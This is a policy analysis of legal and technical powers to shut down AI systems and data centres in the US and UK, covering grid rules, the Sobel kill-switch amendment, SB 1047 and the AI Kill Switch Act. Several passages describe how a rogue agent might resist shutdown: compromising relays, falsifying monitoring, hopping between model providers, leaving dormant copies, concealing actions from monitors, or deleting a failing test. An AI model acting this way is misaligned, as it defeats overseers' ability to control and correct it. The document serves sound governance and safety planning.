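Data centres often run without grid power. In July 2024, a line fault in Northern Virginia led about 60 of them to switch to backup power almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the non-profit watchdog for the grid. Demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 MW, and staff took hours to reconnect the sites by hand. Colgan and colleagues list two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The US government now relies on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that households could have more grid power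 for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

The effect of disconnecting a facility from the grid depends on who controls its generators, which is normally the facility operator. If the operator is willing to help, it can open its own breakers without the utility. If it refuses or is compromised, it can leave the generators running after the grid supply is cut. An order to the utility would then need to be accompanied by orders covering the generators, the fuel deliveries and any gas pipeline. Otherwise, police would have to enter the site, where they could open the breakers themselves.

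### Laws that already allow disconnection

Texas already requires some of the necessary equipment. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, covers customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, so the 100-megawatt site would qualify. Customers of that size connecting after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply during load shedding, when the grid operator orders forced cuts to avoid a wider blackout. In a shortage, the operator, ERCOT, can also require large customers with substantial backup generation to start their generators or reduce their demand. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to the state's Public Utility Commission.

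ERCOT could physically use this equipment to cut off an AI system's grid supply, but its legal authority to do so would be weak because the Act deals with electricity shortages. A rogue agent at a data centre creates no shortage, and a company that lost its supply could argue in court that ERCOT had exceeded its powers. The Texas legislature could add an AI emergency as a separate ground for disconnection, with its own decision-maker and standard of proof. It would also have to rewrite the choice between starting generators and reducing demand. Both options relieve the grid equally, but a data centre that starts its generators keeps the agent running.

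The equipment requirement may not cover all of OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, because its first buildings were already operating in 2025. A Texas law also would not apply to New Carlisle, Colossus 2 or any other site outside the state.

The main federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is aimed at supplying electricity rather than cutting it off. It lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, examines how the department used it for the Campbell power plant in Michigan after state and federal regulators had determined that the grid did not need the plant. The department cited a regional shortage as the emergency, which shows how broadly an administration may read the term. But that order was meant to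 increase the supply of electricity, and using the section to withhold electricity from one customer would be a much bolder reading.

Section 215A of the same Act is a closer fit, because it lets the energy secretary order measures to protect critical electric infrastructure once the president declares a grid security emergency. Such an emergency can include an electronic attack on the grid, so the agent in the Brown scenario might meet the condition by breaking into utilities. Attacks on hospitals alone would not trigger the power, because it requires a danger to the grid.

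Other electricity rules are changing for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Power Demand Creates ‘High Likelihood, High Impact’ Grid Risks* reports that NERC plans standards for large AI computing sites, whose sharp swings in demand during training could cause cascading blackouts. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, reports that federal regulators rejected a plan in October 2026 to make data centres bear more responsibility during grid shortages. If such rules eventually require faster disconnection or better communication between sites and grid operators, an AI law could reuse the equipment, but the authority to use it would have to come from outside the electricity rules.

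### The off-switch as a target

Every remote shutdown switch gives attackers a target. A criminal could threaten to shut down a data centre unless its owner pays, and a hostile state could shut down several during a crisis. The damage could spread beyond the data centres' customers to the grid. Disconnecting fifteen 100 MW sites at once would remove 1,500 MW of demand, the same amount that Virginia's grid lost in 2024. Voltage rose then, and grid operators had to step in to lower it. The region had no blackout, but an attacker could disconnect more sites at a worse time.

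Attackers may not need an official off-switch to cut a data centre's electricity. Experts warn that hackers could hijack cloud accounts and use the spikes in demand from AI training to bring down power grids (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts warn hackers could shut down entire power grids*). Refusing to build an off-switch would therefore not remove the danger, though a badly built one would make an attack easier.

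The AI system itself is the other possible attacker, and it would try to block a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point out that an agent might compromise the computers that relay a shutdown order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody issues one. A switch therefore has to resist both people who try to trigger it wrongly and an agent that tries to block it. Safeguards against wrongful shutdowns can make it easier for an agent to block a justified one. If a shutdown needs unanimous approval from ten officials, for example, an agent only has to delay or deceive one of them.

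Digital signatures let a site detect forged orders. The authority signs each order with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to sign anything. The order should name the target and expire after a short time, so that nobody can record a genuine order and send it again later. Signatures do not help if someone steals the secret key or tricks the official who holds it.

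Requiring several approvers deals with part of that risk. Suppose five officials hold keys and any three can order a shutdown. Assume each has a 5 per cent chance of having lost control of their key and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Rule | Chance that attackers control enough keys | Chance that too few officials are available |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 5% | 10% |
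| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| All five | Less than 0.0001% | 41% |

The middle row comes from adding up the cases in which at least three keys are compromised, or at least three officials are unavailable. On these assumptions, requiring three of five officials does better than relying on one, against both compromised keys and unavailable officials. But it is generous to assume that each failure is independent. A telephone network outage could cut off all five officials, and an agent with convincing false evidence could mislead all five. Keys on different systems and approvers in different organisations would help, though nobody can reliably estimate how much.

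Requiring someone on site to carry out the shutdown limits what a remote intruder can do. The authority sends a signed order, staff confirm it by a separate channel, and a person at the site opens the breakers by hand. This takes some minutes and depends on someone being there, but an intruder cannot cut the building's power just by breaking into a government computer. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) goes further and recommends mechanical breakers that have no internet connection and trip automatically. The lack of a connection is attractive, but automatic tripping is less so because the breaker needs a signal that distinguishes an emergency from normal operation, and an attacker could imitate that signal.

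Drills would show whether the shutdown procedures work. A site could practise on a few racks, record how long each step takes and check that the batteries and generators work as expected. Staff would also learn to recognise a genuine order. A drill on the whole site would be more convincing but would interrupt every customer, so a regulator might accept frequent small tests and an occasional full one, perhaps before a new building opens. Drills should also test whether staff refuse a forged order, because a shutdown switch is more dangerous than having none if staff would use it on a forged order.

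### When copies run elsewhere

Even a perfectly executed shutdown stops only the copies in one building. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that an agent might keep running after losing its model. The program that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code. If OpenAI's model stops responding, the harness can switch to Anthropic's, then to a model on a private cloud, then to a Chinese one. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

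That may be right if the aim is a guarantee, but it is too pessimistic about the usual case. A harness needs a working account with each new provider, and providers can close those accounts if they learn about them in time. A harness that runs an openly published model on its own hardware doesn't need these accounts, so it is harder to contain.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two stages. Containment stops the incident from growing by denying the system data centres, networks, power, production and robots. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system needs all five to operate on a global scale, but that some of them alone may be enough for it to survive locally. The second stage, which he calls threat neutralisation, removes the system before anyone relaxes the containment, because a rogue system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices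 and restart them once normal service returns.

Reopening a data centre needs as much care as closing it. Before returning the servers to service, staff would have to wipe them, restore software from copies that predate the intrusion, issue new credentials and keep the saved evidence on a machine with no network connection. Other companies would need to search their own systems for the same files and keys before the first site reopens. If one of them misses a copy, the shutdown will have achieved little more than a delay.

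Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidental loss of control from a system that deliberately resists. In an accident, such as many trading or purchasing agents driving one another into a spiral, an automatic breaker can stop the problem by cutting the connection between them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading. He thinks companies and regulators could install such breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. A system that resists will adapt to any automatic response, so he proposes deliberate escalation, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally power and production. At the last stage, officials would knowingly accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. A government that cannot yet cut power to a single building in an orderly way is not ready to attempt a shutdown on that scale.

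In a preliminary study for RAND, Vermeer examines three options against a rogue AI system that has already spread around the world: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. The explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics over a wide area. Both the pulse and the internet shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, water systems and the people trying to organise the response. The specialised programs could do less damage, if someone had built and tested them beforehand and could keep control of them.

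These options make early containment look easy, but it depends on knowing where the hardware is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest rating for technical readiness to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and imposing controls at the site, including switches that disable chips. It gives a middling rating to gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres. The ratings cover only technical readiness, so they are compatible with the Brown finding that American officials lack a fast lawful way to cut the power.

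Gruetzemacher lists other recent planning work, including RAND's on how organisations should prepare and coordinate and which institutions governments need, and a more specific playbook from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Such preparation matters because, even with a working shutdown switch, the people who could act may spend the decisive hours arguing about whether they have really lost control. Agreeing on a threshold in advance, and naming a person to apply it, would shorten that argument.

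Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when both perform poorly. That may be true of crude measures such as closing a national network, which stop an agent wherever it is. But closing one data centre works only if responders know which one the agent is running in, and nobody knew that during the attack on Hugging Face.

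## The British proposal for emergency powers over data centres

In 2026 a group of British MPs proposed giving the government a fast and lawful way to shut down a data centre in an AI emergency, a power that Colgan and colleagues found missing in the United States. They proposed it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cybersecurity regulation for the first time. The government turned down a similar amendment in the House of Lords in September, but by October it was using the same Bill to seek powers over the companies that develop AI models.

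### What the Bill would require

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, as Clark reports in *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. The designation put them in the same category as power stations and water supplies but set no security standards for them. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that data centres have never had minimum statutory standards for cybersecurity or resilience.

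The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would provide these emergency powers by adding data centres to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the regulations already cover energy, transport, water, health and digital services such as cloud computing.

Whether a site is covered depends on its rated IT load, the power its computing equipment normally receives. The threshold is 1 MW for a shared colocation site and 10 MW for a site that one organisation runs only for its own use. According to Gowling WLG, the threshold is higher for private sites because their outages usually affect the public less.

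One megawatt supports about 690 H100 chips, enough to run 43 copies of a trillion-weight model, on the assumptions used earlier for the 100-megawatt site. A company could run nearly 400 copies for its own use in a 9-megawatt building and stay below the threshold.

In committee in February, Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Commons, defended capacity as a proxy for how essential a site is (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). He added that the Bill's separate rules for critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on. Both tests measure how much others depend on a site, which has little to do with how dangerous its software could be.

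Operators above the thresholds would have three main duties:

- They must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risks and keep the service running, for example through spare equipment and recovery plans. A statutory code of practice would explain what counts as appropriate.
- They must tell Ofcom, the communications regulator, about serious incidents and near misses within 24 hours of learning of them, and give fuller details within 72 hours.
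- They must register with Ofcom within three months of designation and answer its requests for information.

Ofcom would inspect sites, order repairs and impose fines. Gowling WLG expects the fines could be significant where a breach continues. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was to designate the operators and write the code. That department no longer exists, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill.

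These duties concern the operator's own networks and systems. If an AI agent attacked hospitals from a tenant's servers while the data centre ran normally, the operator might not have to report it. One amendment that MPs debated in June would have required technical details of incidents involving machine learning to be sent to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours, but only if someone had already reported the incident.

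### Where the Bill stands

Ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists Lords committee sittings on 1 and 3 September. The Bill had reached report stage in the Lords by late September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The Lords were due to debate a final set of government amendments on 26 October.

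It is unclear whether the Bill has since received Royal Assent, the final step to becoming law. Clark's briefing of 23 November still has a section on government proposals to reform data-centre resilience, which suggests the Bill had not received it by then. Either way, operators almost certainly do not have to meet the data-centre duties as of December 2026, because Gowling WLG expects the duties to start only after ministers have made further regulations and written the codes of practice.

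### Sobel's clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, drew up the emergency powers with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs signed the amendment: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell of Labour.

The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause would have let ministers create a shutdown power through regulations, rather than creating one directly, so much of the detail is missing. Its main provisions are below, in roughly the order in which they would apply.

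| Stage | What the clause provides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Shutdown equipment, a secure channel to the minister and regular emergency drills | Data centre operator |
| Order | Shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that it runs | Secretary of State |
| Within seven days | A report to Parliament with reasons, and steps towards a debate in each House | Secretary of State |
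| If the operator breaks the rules | Closing the premises, turning off systems or taking other necessary action | Secretary of State or a person they designate |
| After such action | Written notice of the action and the reasons, and of the right to go to court | Secretary of State |
| Court review | Confirming, changing or cancelling the requirements, adding new ones or ordering compensation | High Court |
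| Before restarting | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat | Data centre operator |

The Secretary of State could give the order only in an "AI security or operational emergency". That means the minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that a relevant computer system has been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the result is a "catastrophic risk".

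The proposal defines a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; a significant weakening of Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Disruption to essential services is a fairly low bar for a catastrophe. A ransomware attack that spread through many hospitals could meet it if an AI agent had helped. Closing a large data centre might also disrupt essential services on a large scale, but the clause does not require the minister to weigh that harm against the one the order would prevent.

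In another respect the definition is surprisingly narrow, because the AI system must be one that the data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A model that a developer is still training or testing would normally not qualify. If OpenAI's unreleased research model had been running in Britain in July, the minister would probably have had no power to shut it down under this clause.

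The enforcement provisions also have a gap. An operator commits an offence by failing to meet the requirements on equipment, secure channels, drills and restarting. Officials can turn off the systems themselves only if the operator has committed such an offence or they reasonably suspect it has. But the clause does not clearly make it an offence to disobey the shutdown order. A company that met all the other requirements could therefore refuse to shut down, and the minister would have to argue over what the regulations mean. Ministers could fix this by adding a duty to obey when they write the regulations.

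The proposal requires officials to notify an operator only if they have stepped in themselves, and then as soon as is reasonably practicable after acting. An operator that obeyed the minister's order would have no stated right to written reasons, although it could read them in the report to Parliament. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described a stronger protection, reporting that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown so that they could challenge it in court.

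A single minister could give the order without anyone else's approval. This makes it quick, but an attacker would have to deceive only one office. The secure channel would help against forged orders. The drills would test whether staff could receive and carry out a real order safely, but the clause does not require the drills to test whether staff would reject a false one.

The remaining subsections would have required guidance for planning and licensing authorities on how to use their own powers to support the rules. For example, a planning authority might have asked for separate power controls before approving a new building. The minister would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including the development of systems that "can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

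ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes that phrase as a definition of superintelligence, perhaps the first in any law. The phrase has less legal effect than this implies, because it only identifies a subject for the six-monthly reports and the emergency power does not depend on it.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June together with many others. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that three amendments went to a vote that day. The House voted 255 to 77 against one that would have required a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology. The Bill went to the Lords the next day without Sobel's clause.

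### One suspect tenant among many

Most of the practical difficulty lies in buildings that several organisations share. Suppose the clause had become law and an order reached a colocation site with 10 MW of computing equipment. An AI company's servers use 4 MW, a bank's payment systems 2 MW, a hospital group's patient record systems 0.5 MW, and other firms' equipment the rest. Investigators suspect one AI agent, whose model needs only two servers and about 20 kW.

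How precisely the operator can act depends on where the agent runs and what it has already broken into.

| Situation | What the operator could isolate | What else it would cut |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on the AI company's own servers, in a locked cage with separate cables and circuits | The cage's internet links, its cables to other tenants and then the power to its racks | The AI company's other work, and any service it provides to the bank or hospital |
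| The agent runs on a cloud provider's servers, which also hold the patient records | The cloud provider's racks as a group | The patient records, unless the cloud provider can pick out the suspect account |
| The agent has broken into the network that controls the building | Nothing it can rely on, short of the whole site's internet connection or power | Every tenant, including the bank and the hospital |

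In the first case, the operator can shut down the AI company's cage without interrupting the hospital's or the bank's power, cooling or internet connection. Staff can unplug the cage's cables by hand and, after someone has saved the evidence, open the breakers on its racks. They need an accurate record of the cables because tenants in these buildings often connect their servers directly to one another, and a forgotten link between the AI company and the bank would leave the agent a way out.

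In the second case, the order has gone to the wrong company. The data centre operator sees racks that belong to a cloud provider and cannot tell the agent's work from the hospital's. The cloud provider could suspend one account in minutes, but Sobel's clause put its equipment and drill requirements only on data centre operators. The minister could target the AI system and leave the building open, which is the right choice here, but the operator would have to ask the cloud provider to carry out the order.

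Only in the third case might a minister reasonably close the whole site. This would turn off 10 MW of equipment, roughly 500 times the power the suspect model uses. The bank may have a second site that takes over its payments automatically. If the hospital has no second site, its staff would go back to paper, with some risk to patients. Disconnecting the site from the internet first would spare the tenants' servers and data but would still interrupt both services.

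A regulator could reduce this damage in advance by requiring operators to keep a list of the essential services in each building, separate those services' cables and circuits from the ones used by large AI tenants, and record whom to call at each cloud provider. Drills would expose errors in the list and let the hospital rehearse a move to another site. The Bill's ordinary duty to plan for recovery might support some of this, even if Parliament never creates a shutdown power.

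Court review would come too late to help the patients. Under Sobel's clause, the operator or provider could apply to the High Court, which could award compensation, but the text does not mention the other tenants. The hospital would probably have to rely on its contract with the operator, or on the court's general power to make any order it thought fit.

### The arguments and the replies

Sobel's case for the powers is that Britain is unprepared for two threats. He told *The Telegraph* that coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure were a serious threat, and that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". In the Commons he argued that having data centres on British soil allows the government to regulate them, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

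Computer Weekly reported that Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, said the government could use the power to stop attackers from using British data centres for cyberattacks, and to intervene if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The proposal's text supports the first use much better than the second, because it covers only AI systems that a data centre has made available to users or essential services.

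Peers took up the idea, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords for use if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government gave its main reply later, in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government saw little point in blocking a dangerous model in Britain if it remained available elsewhere. Mondaq quotes the government's official line that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

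That objection is strong when the model runs abroad, as most of the best ones do. Britain's data centres have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts, only about twice the computing load of Amazon's New Carlisle site. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), Britain also has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. If Britain ordered a data centre to close, an American company could still serve the same model from Virginia, and an attacker could still use it.

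But the reply does not address an attack launched from servers in Britain, which is the case Miotti's argument is about. He said Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot respond to threats on its own soil. Stopping the local servers could interrupt an attack and preserve evidence even if the attacker later moved abroad. The effect would depend on how quickly the attacker could move, and neither side has offered evidence about that.

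*Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that an emergency shutdown could do more damage than the AI agent it was meant to stop, because large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure. The piece adds that no shutdown power would have prevented two incidents of 2026, which it blames on poor configuration and monitoring. Anthropic disclosed one of them, in which its models reached real systems during misconfigured tests. In the other, more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared in May on RubyGems, a registry of shared software, and researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents.

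Sobel's clause partly addresses the point about damage, since it would let the minister order the shutdown of one AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running. This works only if the operator can find and isolate that system, as in the first of the three cases above. The point about prevention is right, but an emergency power is meant for incidents that prevention has failed to stop. ThoughtSpot's executive wants companies to be able to cancel a particular agent's access without affecting anything else. Good drills would test that ability, so the two proposals are more compatible than they seem.

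A third group of critics accepted the emergency power but thought it insufficient. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports their view that British firms must also rely less on foreign technology. In June, British users lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision made in Washington. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the withdrawal in that month's debate as an example of how a foreign government's decision could upset British plans.

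The government agrees with much of this diagnosis. In October, Narayan called dependence on foreign technology a question of national security and "also a question of democratic power", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But MPs had voted down the proposed strategy on foreign technology four months earlier.

MPs in the June debate had another concern about remote switches. The chair of the committee on national security strategy recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. An official switch for data centres would raise the same concern if a hostile state could get hold of it.

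### Whether ministers could order a shutdown anyway

The Bill has a separate power that might serve some of the same purposes. Part 4 lets the Secretary of State give directions to companies for reasons of national security, and clause 43 lists requirements that a direction may impose on a regulated company. In August the government proposed new wording for the Bill's summary of this power. UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes directions as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

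The proposal could reasonably be read to cover an AI emergency. The operator of the 10 MW site would be a regulated company once the department designated it. An AI agent attacking hospitals and power companies clearly threatens national security, and an order to disconnect one tenant would be a fairly ordinary security measure.

Closing the whole building is harder to justify under the same wording, because the Bill exists to keep essential services running and a data centre above the threshold is itself an essential service. A judge might expect Parliament to have authorised its closure more clearly, especially if a hospital had lost its records as a result. However the wording is read, the power would not reach an operator below the thresholds unless that operator counted as a critical supplier, and it would not cover an accident that endangered lives without affecting national security.

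Even a valid direction might fail, because a minister who first used the power during an attack might find that the operator had no way to isolate the tenant. Sobel's clause would have made operators install equipment and rehearse before any emergency. Ministers could reduce the risk of failure without a new shutdown law by putting tenant isolation and drills in the code of practice for data centres.

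Parliament would probably learn less about directions than about orders under Sobel's clause. In February Narayan told MPs that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise even directions that the government had partly censored. He then wrote to them that the government would lay copies before Parliament by default, except where national security made this impossible (TheyWorkForYou, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). An MP on the committee objected that this differed slightly from his first answer. Sobel's clause had no such exception and set a limit of seven days.

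In October the government turned its attention to AI developers. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), ministers said on 12 October that they would explore stronger protection for essential services against AI and look at how companies could report near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained to IT Pro that the plan included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

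A week later the government tabled an amendment that went further. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for officials to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Smith emphasises very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse.

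On Smith's reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier under the Bill whenever an energy company or data centre used its model. If critical suppliers can also receive national-security directions, a minister could then send an order to the developer. That would be more useful than an order to a data centre, because it was the developer that finally stopped the models in both emergencies of 2026.

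The order would be difficult to enforce because the leading developers are American, and a British minister could do little to a company that ignored it except penalise its business in Britain. Smith also worries that more regulation would slow British access to new models, which many companies need to find flaws in their own software. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union.

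## American bills that would require a shutdown capability

American law could bind the leading AI developers far more easily than a British minister could. Legislators have proposed two bills requiring AI companies to keep a working off-switch. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to developers and to operators of very large computing clusters. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply to companies that already earn a lot from a powerful model, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to use the off-switch.

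### Developers and clusters under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million.

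Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled, such as a copy or a fine-tuned version. Developers that published their weights therefore had no duty to stop copies that other people were running.

The developer also had to set out in advance when it would carry out a full shutdown. When shutting a model down, it had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a power company used the model to balance its network, for example, the developer might warn the company first. The bill gave no rule for weighing this risk against the danger of leaving the model running, but Perez credits it as the first proposal to recognise that stopping an AI system can itself cause harm.

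SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. This duty, which came with a set of customer checks, would have applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version mentions only resources used for training, so legislators may have widened the duty later.

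A cluster counted as large if its machines had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory do 10²⁰ calculations per second. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ per second at the precision developers often use for training, and about twice as many at a lower precision. The bill did not specify the precision, so the threshold was between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, or a site of roughly 100 to 200 MW. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would do 10²⁶ calculations in just under twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so they would need about a month.

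SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue a company that broke the rules and ask the court for an injunction, but it would not have let any state official order a shutdown.

### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill selecting models by size. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

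None of these reasons specifically concerns the shutdown duty. Newsom was right that training cost is a poor measure of danger, since a small model built for cyberattacks could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. But the complaint about basic functions has less force against the shutdown clause than against the bill's safety plans and audits, because a developer that can switch off a large model can do so whatever its customers use it for. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the whole bill, called it the best light-touch bill anyone was going to get in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

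Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). California's later law on advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents but does not give anyone the power to interrupt a model.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

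The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the US House of Representatives, would apply to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, or a product that includes one. It must offer the technology to others through an online service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

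These duties would begin only after a year of large sales, whereas SB 1047's would have begun before training. A start-up that released its first powerful model in January 2027 might have no duties until January 2028, however dangerous the model was. The Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days and could change the definitions of covered companies and systems.

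Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they wrote these rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for a shutdown order.

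The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
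- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires harm. Read literally, the fourth is very broad, since a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The company would have to report that within 15 days, and the Secretary could respond with an order, which would have to be proportionate. Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents rather than imminent harm. That is fair where the trigger is deaths or damage, but an agent that has hidden its actions from a monitor may not have hurt anyone yet.

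After an order, the company would have to save the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of how it ran), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check its compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress. According to Perez, no other American proposal requires companies to preserve weights and telemetry when they stop a system.

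A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill does not say when an order expires or what the company must show before it restarts the system.

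| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When a developer's duties begin | Before training | After a year with $500 million in revenue |
| Duties for cloud providers | Yes, for customers with enough computing to train a covered model | None for renting out servers |
| Does it cover training? | Yes | Not clearly |
| Who can require a shutdown | A court | The Homeland Security Secretary |
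| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Verification after an order |
| Maximum fine for a developer | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an order |
| Maximum fine for a cluster operator | $50,000, then $100,000 for each later violation, up to $10 million for related violations | None |

The federal fines are heavy for a company near the threshold. If it earned $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, defying an order could cost it almost fifteen times what it earned.

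Under the bill, a violation that results from a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This loophole could cover an off-switch that failed in an emergency, and the bill does not require drills that might reveal the fault beforehand. CISA could require drills when it writes the rules.

### A fine-tuned model on two rented servers

The Brown University scenario of a mid-sized firm whose agent gets out of control is a good test of both bills. Suppose the firm licenses a model that cost $400 million to train and receives a copy of the weights. It spends $3 million fine-tuning the model for cyber operations and earns $60 million a year by selling access to the agent. The agent runs on two eight-chip servers in a colocation building, rented from a cloud provider, and it starts breaking into hospital computer systems.

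The table shows which companies would have had a duty to be able to stop it.

| Company | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | No, because it does not control the firm's copy | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Mid-sized firm | No, because it did too little fine-tuning | No, because it earns too little |
| Cloud provider | No, because two servers are too few to train a covered model | No, because it rents out servers and does not operate the model |
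| Facility operator | No | No |

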